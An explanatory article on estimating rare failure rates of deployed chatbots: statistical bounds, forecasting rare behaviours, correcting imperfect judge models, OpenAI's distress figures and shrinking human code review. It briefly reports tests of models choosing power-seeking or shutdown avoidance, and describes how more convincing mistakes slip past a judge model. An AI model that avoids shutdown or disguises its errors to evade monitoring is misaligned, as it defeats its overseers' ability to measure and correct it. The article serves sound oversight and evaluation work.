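A company that knows 0.1% of its billion replies are bad still doesn't know which million they are. A check that classifies nearly every reply correctly can also give a badly wrong total when failures are rare, because its false alarms may outnumber the failures. If the company knows how often the check makes each kind of mistake, it can estimate the total accurately even when many individual classifications are wrong.

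### What a clean sample can rule out

Suppose reviewers read *n* replies at random and find no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% limit is the rate at which a clean sample would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

| Random replies read, all clean | Failure rate could still be | Failures per billion replies |
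|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 million |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1,000 |

Reading 3 million replies at a minute each takes 50,000 hours, or about a year's work for 25 people. A claim in a safety case that the failure rate is below one in a million requires that much reading or some other kind of evidence.

The limit is an upper bound rather than an estimate, since the true rate may be zero. One failure in 3,000 replies raises the bound to about 0.16%. The formula also assumes reviewers recognise every failure. If they notice only half, the bound doubles to 6/n. 3,000 replies from 100 long conversations are weaker evidence than 3,000 from separate conversations, because bad replies tend to cluster in the same conversation.

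A low average failure rate can hide a high rate on one subject. If 1% of the traffic concerns medicines, a sample of 3,000 replies contains about 30 on that subject. Even if none of those 30 fail, the failure rate for medicines could still be nearly 10%. An operator worried about medicines should sample more of those replies and give each one less weight when calculating the overall rate. A zero-retention agreement may prevent the operator from keeping the replies it needs for this.

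### Forecasting failures before they happen

A model that refuses a prompt once might still comply once in a thousand attempts, so reading one reply per prompt can miss the risk. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely a model was to comply with each prompt in a small test. They then used the riskiest test prompts to predict how likely it would be to comply with the riskiest prompts in a much larger deployment.

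A failure that is unlikely on any one prompt can become likely across many. If 10,000 prompts each have a one in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful reply, the chance of at least one harmful reply is about 63%.

Let *Q(n)* be the probability that only one prompt in *n* exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that its logarithm often follows a power law:

−ln Q(n) = c × n⁻ᵏ

They estimate *c* and *k* from the ten riskiest test prompts and extend the curve. In this invented example, −ln *Q* shrinks by a quarter each time the number of prompts grows tenfold:

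| Number of prompts (n) | −ln Q(n) | Q(n) | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.1% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.56% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 2.1% | Forecast |

To test the method, they had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they predicted the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% when predicting from 900 prompts to 90,000. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the test prompts. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high, because they give a developer false confidence.

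Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate without generating any replies. In a more realistic test, the team generated at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 prompts and searched them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time. That took at least a million replies, so the method saves less computing than the small number of prompts suggests.

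The method also worked without attackers. Jones and colleagues gave a model 100,000 system prompts and multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method. However, a choice between two written options may not predict what the model would do in open conversation.

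These forecasts covered deployments at most a thousand times larger than the test. Going from 1,000 prompts to a billion is a millionfold increase. Jones and colleagues expect the curve to extend that far, but checking this would be too expensive. They also drew the test and deployment prompts from the same source, whereas real attackers change their prompts when old ones fail. A developer can therefore treat a high forecast as a sign that failures are likely, but a low forecast is weak evidence that a failure will almost never happen.

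### Correcting for an imperfect judge

A judge model can grade far more replies than people can read, but its raw count includes its own mistakes. Its sensitivity is the share of failures it flags, and its specificity is the share of acceptable replies it passes. If it flags a share *f* of all replies, the prevalence π, the true share of failures, is:

π = (f − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

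The formula subtracts the false alarms and then corrects for the failures the judge missed. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to judge models.

Suppose a judge with 90% sensitivity and 99.8% specificity flags 0.3% of replies. It would flag 0.2% even if every reply were acceptable. The true prevalence is (0.003 − 0.002) / 0.898, or about 0.11%, so the raw figure is nearly three times too high. But this result depends heavily on the specificity:

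| Specificity | Corrected prevalence | Failures per billion replies |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.22% | 2.2 million |
| 99.8% | 0.11% | 1.1 million |
| 99.7% | 0% | None |
| 99.6% | −0.11% | Impossible |

An error of 0.1 percentage points in the specificity either doubles the estimate or reduces it to zero. Sensitivity matters much less here, since lowering it from 90% to 80% raises the estimate only from 0.11% to 0.13%.

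To measure the judge's specificity, the company needs people to label replies that the judge has also graded. With 1,000 acceptable replies, the margin of error is about plus or minus 0.28 percentage points, which is wide enough to include every specificity in the table. Reducing it to 0.02 points takes about 190,000 labelled replies. People could estimate the prevalence just as precisely by reading about 86,000 random replies and counting the failures. For failures this rare, calibrating the judge separately can therefore take more human work than estimating the prevalence without a judge.

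The correction is more practical when failures are common. In one example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 labelled answers are enough for a confidence interval ten percentage points wide. An interval that wide could be useful for a benchmark on which a model gets half the questions wrong, but it is about ninety times the prevalence in the example above.

### When a judge grades two models

Companies often compare a new version of a model with the old one, and may use the same judge for both. Suppose both versions fail on 2% of replies, but the new one's mistakes are more convincing, so the judge catches 60% of them instead of 90%. With 99.8% specificity, the judge flags 2.0% of the old version's replies and 1.4% of the new one's. Correcting both figures with the judge's 90% sensitivity on the old version gives failure rates of 2.0% and 1.3%, so the new version appears to fail a third less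 often when its failure rate hasn't changed.

Lee and colleagues favour the Rogan–Gladen formula partly because it still works when the mix of right and wrong answers changes, but it does so only if the judge's error rates stay the same. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested that assumption by having two judges grade answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to benchmark questions with known answers. The table gives each judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses.

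| Subject | Judge | Grading Gemma's answers | Grading Qwen's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

Mistral Large may have done no better than guessing when it judged Gemma's biology answers. The correction formula divides by Mistral Large's score, so a low score magnifies any calibration error. In one comparison, a correction that used the same calibration for both models ranked the worse model above the better one with high confidence.

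Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's accuracy separately on each model. In his simulations, PPI++ performed better than the Rogan–Gladen formula. PPI++ bases its estimate on people's labels for the model under test and uses the judge's verdicts only to refine it. Labeling each model's outputs removes most of the benefit of reusing old labels, but an operator that compares versions without new labels may mistake a change in the judge's accuracy for a change in the model.

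Most chatbot replies have no answer key like Fiedler's, so experts have to label them, and experts disagree. Fan and colleagues' claim checker agreed with the consensus of two students nearly as often as the students agreed with each other. OpenAI found that clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply about mental health was desirable. If two clinicians made independent errors at the same rate, that level of agreement would mean each was wrong about 13% to 18% of the time. Labels with that many errors can't establish whether a judge's specificity is 99.7% or 99.8%.

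### OpenAI's figures on users in distress

The clinicians' ratings come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), a rare attempt by a developer to publish prevalence estimates from live traffic. OpenAI had updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to users in distress. To measure the effect, it analyzed live traffic, automatically graded more than 1,000 hard conversations in each area, and had psychiatrists and psychologists rate more than 1,800 replies.

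| Measure | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users showing signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Messages showing signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Drop in undesired replies, live traffic | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Replies meeting the policy on hard tests, before and after | 27%, 92% | 77%, 91% | 50%, 97% |
| Drop in undesired replies against GPT-4o, rated by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |

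The small percentages in the first two rows represent many people. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the October share still held, about 1.35 million of them showed explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent each week.

These rows describe what users wrote, not how often the model failed them. For failures in live traffic, OpenAI gives only the percentage by which they fell, so the number that remain can't be calculated from its figures. In a billion messages, about 500,000 would contain signs of suicidal thoughts. If 2% of the replies to those messages had been undesired, a 65% drop would reduce the number of undesired replies from 10,000 to 3,500. If 20% had been undesired, the same drop would reduce it from 100,000 to 35,000.

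OpenAI estimates that about one message in 10,000 shows signs of psychosis or mania, but warns that small differences in how it measures such rare conversations can greatly change the results. At that rate, a detector with a specificity of 99.99% would raise about as many false alarms as there were real cases. OpenAI doesn't give its detector's sensitivity or specificity, so outsiders can't correct the estimate for detection errors.

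The results from the hard tests don't carry over directly to live traffic. On those tests, failures fell by 89% for mental health, 61% for suicide and self-harm and 94% for emotional reliance, while in live traffic they fell by 65%, 65% and about 80%. The clinicians' ratings support the claim that replies improved, but they don't show how accurate the automated grader was, because the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o and the automated tests compared it with the previous GPT-5.

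### Live traffic and hard tests can disagree

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (November 2025) added early results from live A/B tests, in which different users get different versions of the model. On emotional reliance, GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than its predecessor on the hard tests but better in live traffic, and OpenAI had high statistical confidence in the live improvement. Both results could be correct, because the hard tests mostly use long conversations that already contain bad replies from older models. A new model could handle these worse and ordinary conversations better.

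Most of the other live results had low statistical confidence because the A/B tests were small and undesired replies were very rare. If one message in 100,000 got an undesired reply, a test would need about 15 million messages per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a 30% improvement. Developers therefore often have to release a model before they can measure its rarest failures. OpenAI continues these measurements after launch.

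The later updates contain no new prevalence figures. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe replies improved by 50% in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 16% in ones about harm to others. It doesn't give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

That update also concerns risks that become clear only across several conversations. ChatGPT now keeps short, temporary notes on earlier signs of danger for use in later conversations. A reviewer who reads one random reply at a time would miss such failures, so the company has to sample users' histories to measure them. This gives reviewers more to read and intrudes further on privacy.

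Results are also hard to compare over the years. OpenAI cautions in the system card for GPT-6 Astra that scores from different cards generally aren't comparable, because the policies, graders and test sets change. Nineteen days after publishing the card, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark because it had set up the evaluation incorrectly.

### Where to use human reviewers

Human reviewers can read replies that look suspicious or replies chosen at random. They find more failures per hour among the suspicious replies, but they need a random sample to estimate how many failures are in replies that didn't look suspicious.

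If the judge flags 0.3% of replies and people read 1,000 of those flagged, they should find about 334 real failures, whereas 1,000 random replies would contain about one. They can then calculate that the failures the judge caught make up between 0.09% and 0.11% of all replies, which is a lower bound on the total failure rate. Reading the flagged replies takes far less work than measuring the judge's specificity to the same precision, because the judge has already filtered out most of the acceptable replies.

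To set an upper limit on the total failure rate, people also have to read replies that the judge passed. If they read 3,000 of these and find no failures, missed failures could still add as much as 0.1%. After 4,000 readings, the company would know the failure rate is roughly between 0.09% and 0.21%. Reading more of the replies the judge flagged would narrow only the estimate of the failures it caught, so most additional hours should go to the replies it passed.

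Targeted tests can establish that a safeguard fails badly in particular circumstances. In October 2026, Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reported on more than 4,000 prompts sent before and after OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents' accounts, and no parent received an alert. If those accounts were typical and the feature was active, zero alerts from a dozen accounts would put the alert rate below about 22%, with 95% confidence.

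According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to start working after a parent links an account, so most of the tests may have ended before the alerts were active. The testers answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough, and that only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations eventually produced alerts. Records of when each account's alerts became active would resolve this dispute, but a larger sample wouldn't. The 4,000 prompts also don't give a failure rate for ordinary teenage users, because the testers chose what to ask.

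### Code review and the reversal rate

Software companies can easily measure failure because they record when somebody reverses a code change. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 proposed code changes from January 2024 to April 2026. Output per developer roughly doubled within ten months, and by the end AI had written about 90% of the changes.

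Human review didn't keep pace with the number of changes, which grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%. Yet the share of changes that reversed earlier work declined slightly.

This is good evidence that the code didn't suddenly become much worse. If the new code had often broken the product straight away, developers would probably have reversed more of it. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were also no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature.

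But the reversal rate counts only mistakes that somebody noticed and chose to undo. Roughly:

reversal rate = share with defects × chance that somebody notices × chance that they reverse the change

If 4% of changes have defects, and people notice half of the defective changes and reverse half of those they notice, the reversal rate is 1%. If the defect share doubles to 8% but people notice only a quarter, the rate is still 1%. The drop in human review makes such a shift plausible but doesn't prove it happened. People may also fix a defect without reversing the change, or leave the change in place because too much later code depends on it.

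He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that will be hard to maintain. They also found some evidence against careless review. AI-written changes drew about 9% more human comments than comparable changes and took about 20% longer from the first human review to completion. The problem seems to be that reviewers had too much to read, not that they approved AI-written changes more readily than their colleagues' changes.

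The decline in review isn't limited to this company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers code from 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 level for changes made with AI, and to 46% for changes with no detected AI use. A human other than the author still reviewed about 80% of the changes in the second group, the same share as before. An organisation that counted only completed reviews would have missed the drop in comments.

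### Errors that neither the judge nor the user notices

Suppose a chatbot tells a user that a tax deduction has expired when it hasn't. The user pays too much tax and never finds out. A judge model with the same outdated information passes the reply. The company receives no complaint and no flag, so it can't tell the exchange from a successful one.

The correction for an imperfect judge doesn't recover errors that the people labelling the calibration data also miss. Suppose 0.2% of replies contain errors, half of them obvious and half subtle. The judge catches 90% of the obvious errors and none of the subtle ones, so its true sensitivity is 45%. If the labellers recognise only the obvious errors, they will measure its sensitivity as 90%. The corrected estimate will then be 0.1%, half the true rate, and a larger sample will make the company more confident in that estimate without fixing the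 error.

One way to look for missed errors is to plant some, as Obeso and colleagues did to test their labelling system. The result applies only to errors like the planted ones, and the person who invents them may not think of the kinds everyone overlooks.

A company can also estimate how many errors its reviewers miss by having two of them check the same outputs separately. Suppose one finds 40 errors and the other finds 30, with 20 in common. The second reviewer found half of the first one's errors. If that reviewer finds about half of all errors, there are about 60 in total, and the two reviewers, who found 50 between them, missed about 10. But the estimate is too low if both tend to miss the same errors, which is likely when the reviewers are judge models with similar training.

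Later events expose some errors, such as when a tax office rejects a claim or a program fails a year after release. A company can check old replies against these outcomes, but by then it may have replaced the model that wrote them. Otherwise, it can have experts investigate a small random sample from scratch, using original sources and asking users what happened next. If each reply took a day, 100 replies would take one expert about five months of work. Even if all 100 were correct, the rate of hidden errors could still be about 3%, or 30 million in a billion replies.
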